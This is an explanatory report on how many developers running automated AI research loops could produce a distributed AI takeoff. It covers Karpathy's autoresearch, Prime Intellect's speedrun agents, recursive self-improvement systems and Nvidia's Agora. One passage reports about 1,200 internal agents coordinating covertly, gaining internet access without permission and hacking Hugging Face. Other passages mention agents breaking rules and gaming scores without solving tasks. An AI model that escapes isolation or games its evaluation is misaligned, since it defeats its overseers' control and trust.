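# Distributed AI takeoff: how many developers with automated research could speed up AI progress

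## What a takeoff is, and what would make one distributed

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. A fast takeoff could take months, and a slow one decades. Most descriptions of a fast takeoff involve one company whose AI systems do its research, improve their own successors in private and leave everybody else behind. In a distributed takeoff, many separately owned developers (companies, universities, start-ups, individuals) would contribute materially to the acceleration, and none of them would control it. Whether that could happen depends on how people and machines do AI research, how well the results spread between owners, and who has the computers to use them.

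### How developers build a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network by showing it many examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes, rather than writing its rules by hand.

The work begins with ideas and small experiments. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, tries it on a small, cheap model, and keeps it if it helps. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides the labour between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for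 bugs and assemble datasets. All of this takes labour, and running the experiments also takes computing power, or "compute", which means time on specialised chips.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the later stages. Collecting and cleaning the training data can take a lot of labour. Pre-training, the large run that gives a model its broad knowledge, requires mostly data and compute, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses, for example by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. It needs moderate compute and a lot of labour, though machine-generated training data is reducing the labour. Finally, the developer adds software, such as a chat interface or tools that let the model act on a computer, and deploys the result. Building a leading system from scratch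 now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute, although they are the most conspicuous expense. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs behind its released models. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. If most of a model's cost comes from finding out what works, a developer who learns this from somebody else can avoid much of that cost, and final runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's.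 Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because they have only three companies and wide error bars.

### Good's argument

The idea that AI might speed up its own development goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could presumably do the same, and Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

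Good imagined a single, very expensive first machine, and speculated about simulating a brain's neurons at ten dollars apiece for a hundred billion dollars. But his argument requires only that machines design better machines, and the designer and the design could have different owners. A university's system could find an improvement that a company builds into its next model, and a start-up could then use that model to find another improvement.

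The argument also leaves out how fast this would happen. A machine that can design a better one might still take a long time to do so, and the loop speeds up only if research ability grows faster than further improvements become harder to find.

Current versions of the argument drop Good's threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that can begin well before any machine surpasses everyone at everything. As AI systems get better at research, they add to the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. An intelligence explosion, in this sense, is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI, and it is one way a takeoff could be fast. Chan and colleagues describe four frictions that work against it: diminishing returns as the easy discoveries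 run out, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

Some AI research is already automated. By Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. That figure covers one company and measures how much work was automated, not how much faster research went. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that researchers remain divided on whether recursive improvement will lead to an explosion at all. Participants in the Georgetown workshop were divided too. Some expected compounding gains, while others expected progress to level off, either because better tools yield too little or because a few tasks that still need humans hold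 up everything else. Toner and colleagues came away doubting that evidence could settle the matter in advance, since each camp can explain away the other's observations.

### Software progress and hardware progress

AI improves through better and more plentiful chips, and through software progress. Software progress means improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that yield more capability from the same hardware.

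Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give rough estimates of both in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study. Over the past decade or longer, the computation that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, so reaching a fixed level of performance takes about a third of the computation it took a year earlier. Multiplying the three gives a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They stress that each factor is uncertain, and they cite one estimate of sixfold for algorithmic efficiency.

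An improved AI system can be used for further research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues point out, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction. Most discussion of an intelligence explosion therefore concerns software.

Software progress also spreads between developers more easily than hardware, which matters for a distributed takeoff. It consists of knowledge and files, so copying a training method takes almost no resources, whereas a chip in one company's data centre cannot also be in another's. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a university whose cluster never grew would after three years have the equivalent of 27 times its original computing power, provided that it heard about the improvements and they worked at its scale. Genewein and colleagues also attribute the efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes that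 add up, with breakthroughs playing a smaller part. It is easier to imagine many developers contributing to progress of that kind, though we cannot tell from the figures who made the improvements.

### Three meanings of "decentralised"

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, complained in *The Meaning of Decentralization* (2017) that people in his field used the word "decentralization" constantly and defined it poorly. He separated three largely independent questions: how many people or organisations control a system's computers, how many physical computers there are, and whether the system behaves as one object or as a swarm that would keep working if cut in half. For example, a content delivery network, which stores copies of web pages around the world, behaves like a swarm, but one company controls it.

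For AI research, the distinctions are slightly different. Research can be decentralised in ownership, when many separate parties run it and decide what to do next; in knowledge, when those parties share their results openly; and physically, when the computation takes place on many machines in many places. Any of these can occur without the others.

Suppose a company runs a thousand research agents on its own cluster. A research agent is an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments with little or no human help. No agent is in charge. Each picks its own experiments, posts the results to a shared board and builds on what it finds there. The agents work much like a scientific community, except that one company owns them all, can read every result, decides what to share outside the company and can shut the whole system down. Much of the evidence on cooperating research agents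 comes from systems with a single owner. It can show how agents divide up work, but it is little help in predicting whether rival owners would let their agents divide work with each other.

Even a single owner may not control its agents. Chan and colleagues recount an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents security tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents went well beyond what OpenAI intended. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

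*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, which is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most kinds of thinking, could first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. For example, one agent might gather financial data, another read company filings and a third do the calculations, so that together they can perform an analysis that none of them could do alone. The same caution applies to this hypothesis, because the agents that share the ability could all belong to one firm or each to a different one.

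A distributed takeoff needs spillover, the benefit that one developer gets from another's research, as well as many owners. If ten companies each ran automated research and shared no findings, ownership would be highly decentralised, but the companies would explore many of the same dead ends, and the field would advance only as fast as its fastest member. That company could pull ahead of the others just as in the story of the single laboratory.

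A distributed takeoff requires spillover in more than one direction. For example, a company may release an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. If thousands of people use the model but none of their discoveries are used in later models, the technology has spread widely, but the acceleration still comes from one company.

Many developers can share one building, and one developer can spread its work over several, so physical location matters less than one might expect. MiniMax does its research entirely on rented cloud computers, according to Denain and Wu. SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, both competitors in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Renting does affect who could interrupt the research, because a landlord can cut off a tenant.

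### Between one laboratory and a whole field

A lab-centred takeoff is one driven mainly by automated research inside one or a few leading companies. It and the distributed takeoff are best thought of as two ends of a range. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sketched extreme versions of both, which he called "local" and "global", as part of a longer argument over which to expect. The main contrasts were these:

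| | Lab-centred extreme | Distributed extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| New discoveries | Developers keep most of them secret | Selling or publishing them pays better than hiding them |
| Compatibility | An improvement fits only the system it came from | Improvements move easily between systems |
| Where a system's gains come from | Mostly its own research | Mostly everybody else's |
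| Leads | A short lead grows into a decisive one | Leads stay short, because followers catch up cheaply |
| Outcome | One project can hold back its rivals | Much trade and no overall coordination |

Yudkowsky warned that these dimensions need not move together, and many intermediate cases are possible. For example, several dozen competing companies might each have their own automated research and keep their latest methods secret for as long as they can. They would still learn from one another in ways that Denain and Wu list, such as reading publications, hearing rumours, training on the output of a rival's model, working out methods from how the model behaves, or merely knowing that something is possible. Universities and individuals might add very little, but no company would be in control. As a rough test, the takeoff is distributed if the other companies would keep accelerating at nearly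 the same pace without the leading one, even if the industry is far from open science.

Where a takeoff would fall on this range depends first on how far the leader can advance during the lag, the time before others obtain what it has. A competitor seven days behind is close in an industry that takes a year to make a major advance, but if automated research could make a decisive advance in seven days, the same gap would be enough for the leader to win. Yudkowsky thought that large enough returns from each round of improvement would produce a single winner almost regardless of anything else, so he leaned towards the lab-centred end of the range.

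The lag is partly deliberate. Companies already use new models for their own research before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues expect that a company might hold its best model back for longer as automated research becomes more important to its competitive position. Outsiders would then be doing research with weaker tools than the leaders have.

It also matters whether small experiments can produce findings that are useful for large models. Chan and colleagues judge the evidence to be mixed, since small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers have had some success extrapolating from very small models. If findings carry over, a small laboratory can contribute to a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) even if it cannot afford to train one. Another factor is how well research can be divided among many workers at once. Extra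 researchers tend to duplicate one another's work, and duplication is likely to be worse among separate owners who cannot see each other's failures, though they may also try a wider variety of approaches.

The last question is who has the computers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-resourced developers together were probably using less than half. Others therefore had a great deal of compute, though the estimate does not show how much of it could be used for research. But the leaders' share was rising. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

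## How an automated research loop works outside the largest laboratories

In an automated research loop, a research agent changes a program, tests it, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. A computer has to score each result quickly, because nobody judges the attempts by hand. Several such loops are cheap enough for one person or a small company to run, and their owners have published the code and many of the results.

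### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known example fits on a single graphics chip. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who was by then working independently, released it in March 2026. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) consists mainly of three files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and nobody changes it. The second contains a small language model and the procedure for training it, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of instructions in ordinary English, which the human writes and can revise over time. The agent itself is a commercial coding assistant such as Claude or Codex. Once the human has started it, it repeats this cycle:

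1. It edits the training file, for example by changing the size of the model or how strongly each mistake alters the weights.
2. It trains the small model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures the validation loss, which is how badly the model predicts text that its training data did not contain. Lower is better.
4. It keeps the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise discards it.

The five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. It also makes the experiments comparable, since a bigger model counts as an improvement only if it learns more in the same time. But a faster chip gets through more training in five minutes, so people with different hardware cannot directly compare their results. This is a problem mainly for communities that want to pool their findings.

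Karpathy let an agent work for two days on *nanochat* (2025), his software for training a small chatbot. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, as Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. The agent tested them on a 12-layer model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the gains added up when Karpathy combined the changes, and carried over to a 24-layer model. Training a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on eight H100 chips had taken 2.02 hours and now took 1.80, or 11% less. A second round of changes cut the time to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*.

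Some of the agent's discoveries were oversights in Karpathy's own code, which he had tuned by hand for months. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each word to earlier ones. Still, people had recently made bigger gains on the same measure. Between late January and early March 2026, Karpathy and a second contributor cut the training time from 3.04 hours to 2.02, and most of that reduction came from switching to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia. An agent running autoresearch could not have made that switch, because the data are in the file it may not edit.

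Kahn reports that some critics thought the loop was little more than AutoML, a family of methods that companies such as Google and Microsoft have used for years to tune models automatically. These methods mostly choose changes through random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy replied that a language model is far more powerful because it can write arbitrary code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. He expects agents to do worse at anything "softer", where there is no clear score, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

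### Ten thousand runs at a start-up

Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains AI models, tried something similar with much more computing power. It used the nanoGPT speedrun, researcher Keller Jordan's public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights as efficiently as possible. In the version Prime Intellect chose, contestants may not change the data or the model's design, but they may change the optimizer and related settings, such as the starting weights and the size of each adjustment. The optimizer is the rule that turns the model's mistakes into adjustments of its weights. The score is the number of training steps, or rounds of adjustment, the model needs to reach a fixed validation loss.

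Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in the spring of 2026 during which two agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), worked on this problem. They carried out about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H200s. Claude got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, against a human baseline of 2,990. At $3 an hour, the price *nanochat* gives for the slightly older H100, the chip time would have cost about $42,000. That is a lot for a 2% reduction in steps, although Prime Intellect was using chips that would otherwise have sat idle.

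The agents were not very independent. Prime Intellect's staff intervened around 100 times, mostly to check what was going on, but also when an agent broke the rules, got stuck on one method or needed a restart. Claude repeatedly treated its work as finished, and in its first run it spent about 22 hours waiting for a human to reply. Codex rarely stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

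The agents also relied heavily on other people's ideas. Prime Intellect devoted one phase of the project to new ideas only, and rejected anything that merely recombined published methods. Nothing from that phase beat the baseline. The later records used techniques from the contest's public submissions, which the agents were not good at keeping up with. Claude learned of an important one, Contra-Muon, only because Prime Intellect had to restart it and the new session happened to look at recent submissions. This is encouraging for a distributed takeoff in one way, since it shows knowledge passing from outside contributors to an automated loop, although people supplied most of the ideas in this case.

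### Eighteen models without the internet

In August 2026 the company repeated the exercise without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each run on eight dedicated H200 chips. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. They knew that a better method existed, but had to find everything else themselves. Meanwhile, people in the public contest had made further progress. The latest claim, which the organisers had not yet accepted, was 2,600 steps.

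Training runs vary by chance, so an agent that tries enough random starting points will eventually get a lucky result. Prime Intellect therefore accepted a record only if the recipe passed on average over eight runs, with random starting points that the agent could not choose. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got the best result, reaching 2,726 steps after 8.7 days. It had removed 564 of the 690 steps (81.7%) between the starting recipe and the human claim.

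That figure is the best run of the best model. The median model closed about a quarter of the gap, as one can work out from the full results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. A selection:

| Model | Developer | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
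| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 3,225 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 1.9 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 3,200 | 3,150 | 20.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Kimi K3 is the entry most relevant to whether developers outside the largest laboratories could keep up. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company known for open-weight models. Kimi K3 finished ten steps behind Claude Opus 5, which makes the two models effectively level, since two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps after a day. It beat the best OpenAI model in the test by 112 steps, but Fable 5 was well ahead of all three.

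Most of the winning ideas refined the optimizer. Agents rescaled the weight updates so that no single direction dominated, set upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates, kept the updates large until later in training, and averaged the weights near the end. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with the same ideas, all of which resembled published work.

The models differed most in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models would abandon a whole family of methods after one bad result, sometimes when the problem was a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried ideas that had failed earlier, since a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Kimi K3 deleted two components of its own previous record after a new component made them useless. Fable 5 started testing pairs of changes that were each harmful alone,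 and one late retest saved 31 steps.

GPT-5.5 was used in both studies. It reached 2,950 steps in May with access to public submissions, but only 3,234 in August without them. This is a weak comparison, because the May agents had two weeks, human help and notes from each other, while GPT-5.5's best run in August lasted about a day. But it fits Prime Intellect's observation in the first study that agents of that generation needed a supply of human discoveries to keep improving. Fable 5 went well past the May records without internet access, though its training data may have helped somewhat, since newer models are trained on more recent papers.

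### Why another benchmark found much less

*NanoGPT-Bench*, a test that the AI company Intology built around the same contest, gave a much lower figure. The agents tested, Codex, Claude Code and Karpathy's autoresearch, recovered only 9.3% of the progress that humans had made. They spent most of their computing power on hyperparameters, the numerical settings that a developer chooses before training. Claude Code and autoresearch considered deeper changes to the algorithm but tended not to implement them.

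The two percentages measure different things. Prime Intellect's agents had to reduce the number of training steps and could change little besides the optimizer. In NanoGPT-Bench, agents must reduce the time it takes to train a model to a required quality, so a change that saves steps but makes each one slower may be worthless. People have made gains on that problem in many ways, including new model designs and low-level code that uses the chip more efficiently. An agent that only adjusts settings will miss most of these gains. The human baselines also differ, since NanoGPT-Bench compares agents with five months of work by the contest's community.

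Time and the choice of model probably matter as well. Agents in NanoGPT-Bench had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight chips, while Fable 5 had more than three times as long. Four models, including GPT-5.5, did just as badly on Prime Intellect's easier problem, closing less than 10% of the gap. So 9.3% shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The 81.7% result comes from a narrow problem with a clear score, where people had already shown that a large improvement was possible, so it doesn't measure the share of AI research that agents can now automate.

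### Nine targets instead of one

A loop that optimizes one number will find only the ideas that improve that number. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an October study from the University of California San Diego and Adobe, therefore gave agents nine goals for improving Karpathy's small training program. These included making the model as small as possible, using less training data, memory or time, and making the finished model respond faster. A change counted only if the model still predicted text about as well as the original and stayed within limits on its use of other resources.

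The researchers tested six ways of organising an agent's search, each with two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each search could run up to 100 ten-minute experiments on a single chip. The gains were often large. With Opus 5, the best programs cut the number of weights from 50 million to 13 million, and the memory needed for training from 44 gigabytes to less than half a gigabyte.

The simplest method keeps one program, tries one change at a time and adopts whatever helps, much as Karpathy's loop does. It came second overall with both models, ahead of several elaborate systems. A system with a team of agents came first with Opus 5 but second to last with GPT-6 Astra, when it used only about 30 of its 100 experiments on average. These results suggest that small developers do not need complicated software to run a competitive loop. The study also supports Karpathy's reply to the critics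 who called his loop AutoML. Chen and colleagues included a conventional tuning method that could adjust only a list of settings fixed in advance, and it did worse than every agent.

Across the nine goals, the searches produced 32 distinct findings and accepted 20 of them as improvements. For example, agents trying to shrink the model found that it could use one layer eight times instead of storing eight separate layers. They then let the model learn how much weight to give each pass. Other researchers had recently published a similar idea, and Chen and colleagues note that many of the findings are close to current work in the field without being exact copies.

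Some findings were useful beyond the search that produced them. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent the whole collection of ideas and asked for a better model of the original size, it combined and simplified several of them. After an hour of training, the new model's error on unseen text was 0.911 bits per byte, compared with 0.930 for the original. Programs taken directly from the ten-minute searches did less well. One stayed ahead of the original for about 51 minutes and then fell behind, because the agent had designed its training schedule for a short run. One research team ran all the searches and collected the ideas itself, so we can't tell from the study whether separate owners would share them.

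### Who runs these loops

Karpathy published his code under a licence that lets anyone use it, and companies outside the AI industry soon tried it. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, left it running overnight on an internal model. Kahn reports that it ran 37 experiments and improved performance by 19%. Sina's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026), an article about what the agent learned in twelve weeks, reports that Amazon engineers who work on book recommendations put it into production. Unless businesses like these publish what they find, they may improve their own products without adding to AI research.

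Universities have worked on other stages of model-building. In *AutoTrainess*, a project involving Tsinghua University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents post-train small models, giving each agent one chip and ten hours. When the agents used GPT-5.4 and ordinary programming tools, the resulting models scored 23.2 on average, compared with 7.5 before post-training and 51.1 for the original developers' finished versions. The average rose to 26.9 when the researchers built experienced engineers' knowledge of preparing data, running training and keeping records into the agents' tools.

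The same tools helped a cheaper open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even more, raising its score from 12.1 to 19.6. That is about what GPT-5.4 scored in the same software without the tools. Such know-how is easy to copy, and here it made up for most of the difference between a weaker model and a stronger one. But even the best agent scored only about half as high as the developers' versions.

Start-ups have tried to automate more of the research process. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, chooses its own research questions, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so passing was not especially difficult. Still, this is a different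 kind of achievement from lowering a validation loss, because nobody had told the system in advance which number to improve.

Chinese developers supply several of the models that can drive such a loop, including Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 closed a fifth of the gap in Prime Intellect's August test, although the newer GLM 5.3 set no records. These companies could afford to run loops of their own. By Denain and Wu's estimate, MiniMax has spent enough on research compute to pay for the chip time of Prime Intellect's May project more than 3,000 times over.

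OpenAI has also involved outside researchers through an open contest in training small models. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, many entrants used AI agents, and some of the strongest entries came from carefully tuning existing components. One of these combined the gains from earlier submissions. A leading company can evidently learn from many independent researchers if it is willing to set the problem and check the answers.

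### When automated improvement becomes recursive

None of this necessarily leads to an intelligence explosion. When Karpathy's loop finishes, the small chatbot trains faster, but the agent that did the work is no better at research than before. The chatbot cannot take over the research either, since Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener.

Improvement is recursive only if the gains from one round make the next round more productive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses this definition and adds that greater use of AI in research is not enough to show that recursive improvement is happening. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) drew the same distinction when it excluded systems that improve without becoming better at improving themselves.

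*The Last AI Built by Humans*, by Duan and colleagues (September 2026), divides recursive self-improvement into five levels. According to the summary in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), these range from carrying out improvements, at the lowest level, to improving the process of improvement itself, at the highest. Autoresearch belongs near the bottom because the agent carries out improvements while a human decides how the search works.

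A direct test for recursion is to have the versions of the agent from before and after a round of improvement each try to improve the same program with the same budget. If the newer version achieves more, the loop has made itself better at making improvements.

AIDE², a system from the start-up Weco AI, is the closest anyone outside the largest laboratories has come to this test. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs for a range of tasks, such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code, for example to change how it chooses what to try next or how it keeps track of earlier results.

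Each new version of the research agent gets a grade, which is its average score over all the tasks:

g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here a is the version of the agent, T is the number of tasks, and each r is the score of the agent's final answer to one task on data it has never seen. Hiding this data makes it harder for the agent to get a good grade by exploiting quirks of the test. Every version has the same budget in dollars, so none can get a better grade by spending more. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if the grade goes up.

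In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them raised the grade, from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The starting version had been deliberately simplified, so about 60% of the gain only caught up with the engineers' work, and the rest went beyond it. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four sets of problems that had played no part in the selection, including one in weather forecasting. On a further set of tasks, the rate at which it raised its score without really solving the problem fell from 55% to 32%.

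Throughout those eight days, however, the outer agent remained the engineers' own, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The seven gains therefore show that one AI system can make another better at research, but not whether the improved system would be better at making the next improvement. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting one of the improved agents in charge of the outer loop. It found further improvements, but the results were noisy and more runs would have been too expensive, so the researchers could not tell whether it did better than the engineers' agent.

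The underlying language models did not change either. AIDE² improves only the software around them, which may limit how much it can achieve. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment in which automatically rewriting this software did not consistently beat simply letting the model do more work on each problem, on the same budget. It also describes STOP, an earlier system in which a program for improving other programs worked on its own code. Performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. Whether such a loop improves or gets worse may therefore depend on how good the model is to begin with.

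In a distributed takeoff, different owners would each have to carry out part of the research loop. Kimi K3's results make it plausible that a start-up could discover a better optimizer with somebody else's model. Whether the discovery would improve the next model is much less certain, because Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from a speedrun would work when training a real model, or that anyone would use them.

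## How independent agents build on and check one another's work

An automated loop like Karpathy's follows one line of work, as a single student would. Soon after releasing his, Karpathy proposed that the next step was to emulate a research community, with many agents on many people's computers exploring different directions at once. He modeled this on SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life.

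Running more copies of the loop doesn't achieve this by itself. A hundred copies of one agent, starting from the same program, will probably try many of the same changes, so their owner will get the best of a hundred similar attempts. To do better, the agents need a lasting record of successes and failures, so that each can start from what the others have learned. With that record, they may all pursue the same promising direction, so they also need a way to find neglected ones. Someone other than the discoverer also has to check results, since a false one misleads everyone who builds on it.

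### A research record in Git

The chip company Nvidia built Agora, a system that Zhang, Zou and colleagues describe in *Agora* (2026), to meet these needs. It uses Git, the standard software for tracking versions of code. Each contribution is a permanent snapshot of the agent's files, with a description and references to the earlier contributions it builds on. These references form a graph from the project's first files to its latest results, so an agent can trace any result back to its origins and run the exact code behind it.

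Agents can contribute failed experiments, untested hypotheses, general observations and attempts to reproduce others' results, as well as successes. At the start of each session, an agent runs a command that lists the leading results, open hypotheses, unchecked claims and promising results that few agents have followed up.

Each contribution u has an evidence score, which depends on what other accounts did with it:

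S(u) = Σ w(v), summed over every contribution v that builds directly on u and comes from a different account

An ordinary follow-up adds 5 points to a result's score. A successful reproduction adds 20, a partial one adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 20. A result that three other accounts extended and a fourth reproduced would score 35. Extensions by the result's own author and simple endorsements add nothing, so an agent can't raise its score by citing itself or collecting votes. But the rule works by account, so in an open community one person could register several accounts and have them confirm each other's work.

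A second formula suggests what to work on next. It adds a bonus for neglected ideas to a result's rank:

U(v) = 100·Q(v) + C·√(ln(N + 1) / (n(v) + 1)) + 100·D / √(1 + ρ(v))

Q(v) is the result's rank among the candidates, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The second term is larger when fewer contributions from other accounts descend from the result. The number of these contributions is n(v), and N is the number of follow-ups in the whole project. The third term is larger when fewer contributions have nearly the same description as the result. The server uses a language model to compare the descriptions, and ρ(v) is the number that nearly match. By default, C is 15 and D is 0.5.

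Suppose a project has 1,000 follow-ups. The best result, with 50 descendants and 24 near-duplicates, would score 100 + 5.5 + 10, or about 116. A result better than 60% of the others, with no descendants or near-duplicates, would score 60 + 39 + 50, or about 149, so it would rank higher. Agents can ignore the suggestion.

### Twelve days with thirteen workers

Zhang and colleagues tested Agora on the problem of giving a new language model good starting weights without training it. The agents could draw on 141 existing open-weight models, but they could not simply copy weights across because the new model had an unusual design and its dimensions matched none of the existing ones. Thirteen worker accounts, all owned by Nvidia and running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, chose their own experiments for almost 12 days.

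The workers published 1,703 contributions, including 1,124 with a score, 284 insights and 203 hypotheses. The new model's error fell from 3.39 bits per byte with random weights to 1.899. GPT-2, a conventionally trained model of similar size, has an error of about 1.0, so the workers closed 62% of the gap between random weights and GPT-2.

Most of this progress came very early. The first attempt copied pieces of existing models and had an error of 4.68, worse than random, and the worker published it as a failure. Half an hour later, the same worker set the weights to reproduce GPT-2's predictions of which words are common, which reduced the error to 2.52. Adding predictions of which word tends to follow which reduced it to 2.13. Using one account, the worker had made about 85% of the eventual gain in an hour and a half. Other accounts soon extended the idea. The first 18 scored contributions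 made about 98% of the gain, and the other 1,106 reduced the error by only 0.03 more.

The best result built on 144 earlier contributions, and together they came from 15 accounts. Of the 144 links between these contributions, 115 joined work from different accounts, so the workers did use each other's work. But most of those links involved very small refinements. The last record beat the previous one by 0.0000003 bits per byte, far less than the difference from running the same code on two types of chip.

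The workers also concentrated on the leading line of work. Another account followed up on 194 of the 232 record-setting results within six hours, while side branches were short and soon abandoned. When two accounts posted exactly the same score, they did so within an hour of each other 76% of the time. Some of these pairs may be reruns of a shared ancestor or different methods that happened to give the same score, but workers certainly repeated one another's experiments.

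On May 2, after progress had stalled, Zhang and colleagues intervened by adding the suggestion formula and a display of how concentrated the work had become. The display showed more than a third of all activity in a single cluster of similar ideas. That share depended on how similar two descriptions had to be to count as one idea; at the default setting, the largest cluster would have held about 8%. The researchers also restarted eight of the workers with a new prompt instructing them to look elsewhere if one cluster held more than 30% of the activity.

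Within two hours, one of these workers found a useful change to a part of the model that the leading method left switched off. An hour later, another worker added the change to the leading method and set a new record. The gains were small. The error fell from about 1.905 before the intervention to 1.899 at the end. Because the prompt and the display changed on the same day, Zhang and colleagues can't say which helped.

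Workers posted 165 verifications of 95 results, and none reported a failure. This is good evidence that the workers reported their scores honestly and published code that ran. It's weaker evidence that they checked one another rigorously, because the same code gives exactly the same score on the same type of chip, so an honest report should nearly always pass. In one case the reproduced score differed from the reported one by slightly more than the instructions allowed, and the verifier confirmed the result anyway. Workers could also have chosen not to post failed reproductions, and nobody would know.

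Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that agents can build on a shared record for days, but not that sharing made them faster, because the researchers did not run 13 isolated workers on the same problem with the same computing power. One account achieved so much in the first morning that isolated workers might have come close to the same result.

### Teams against solo agents

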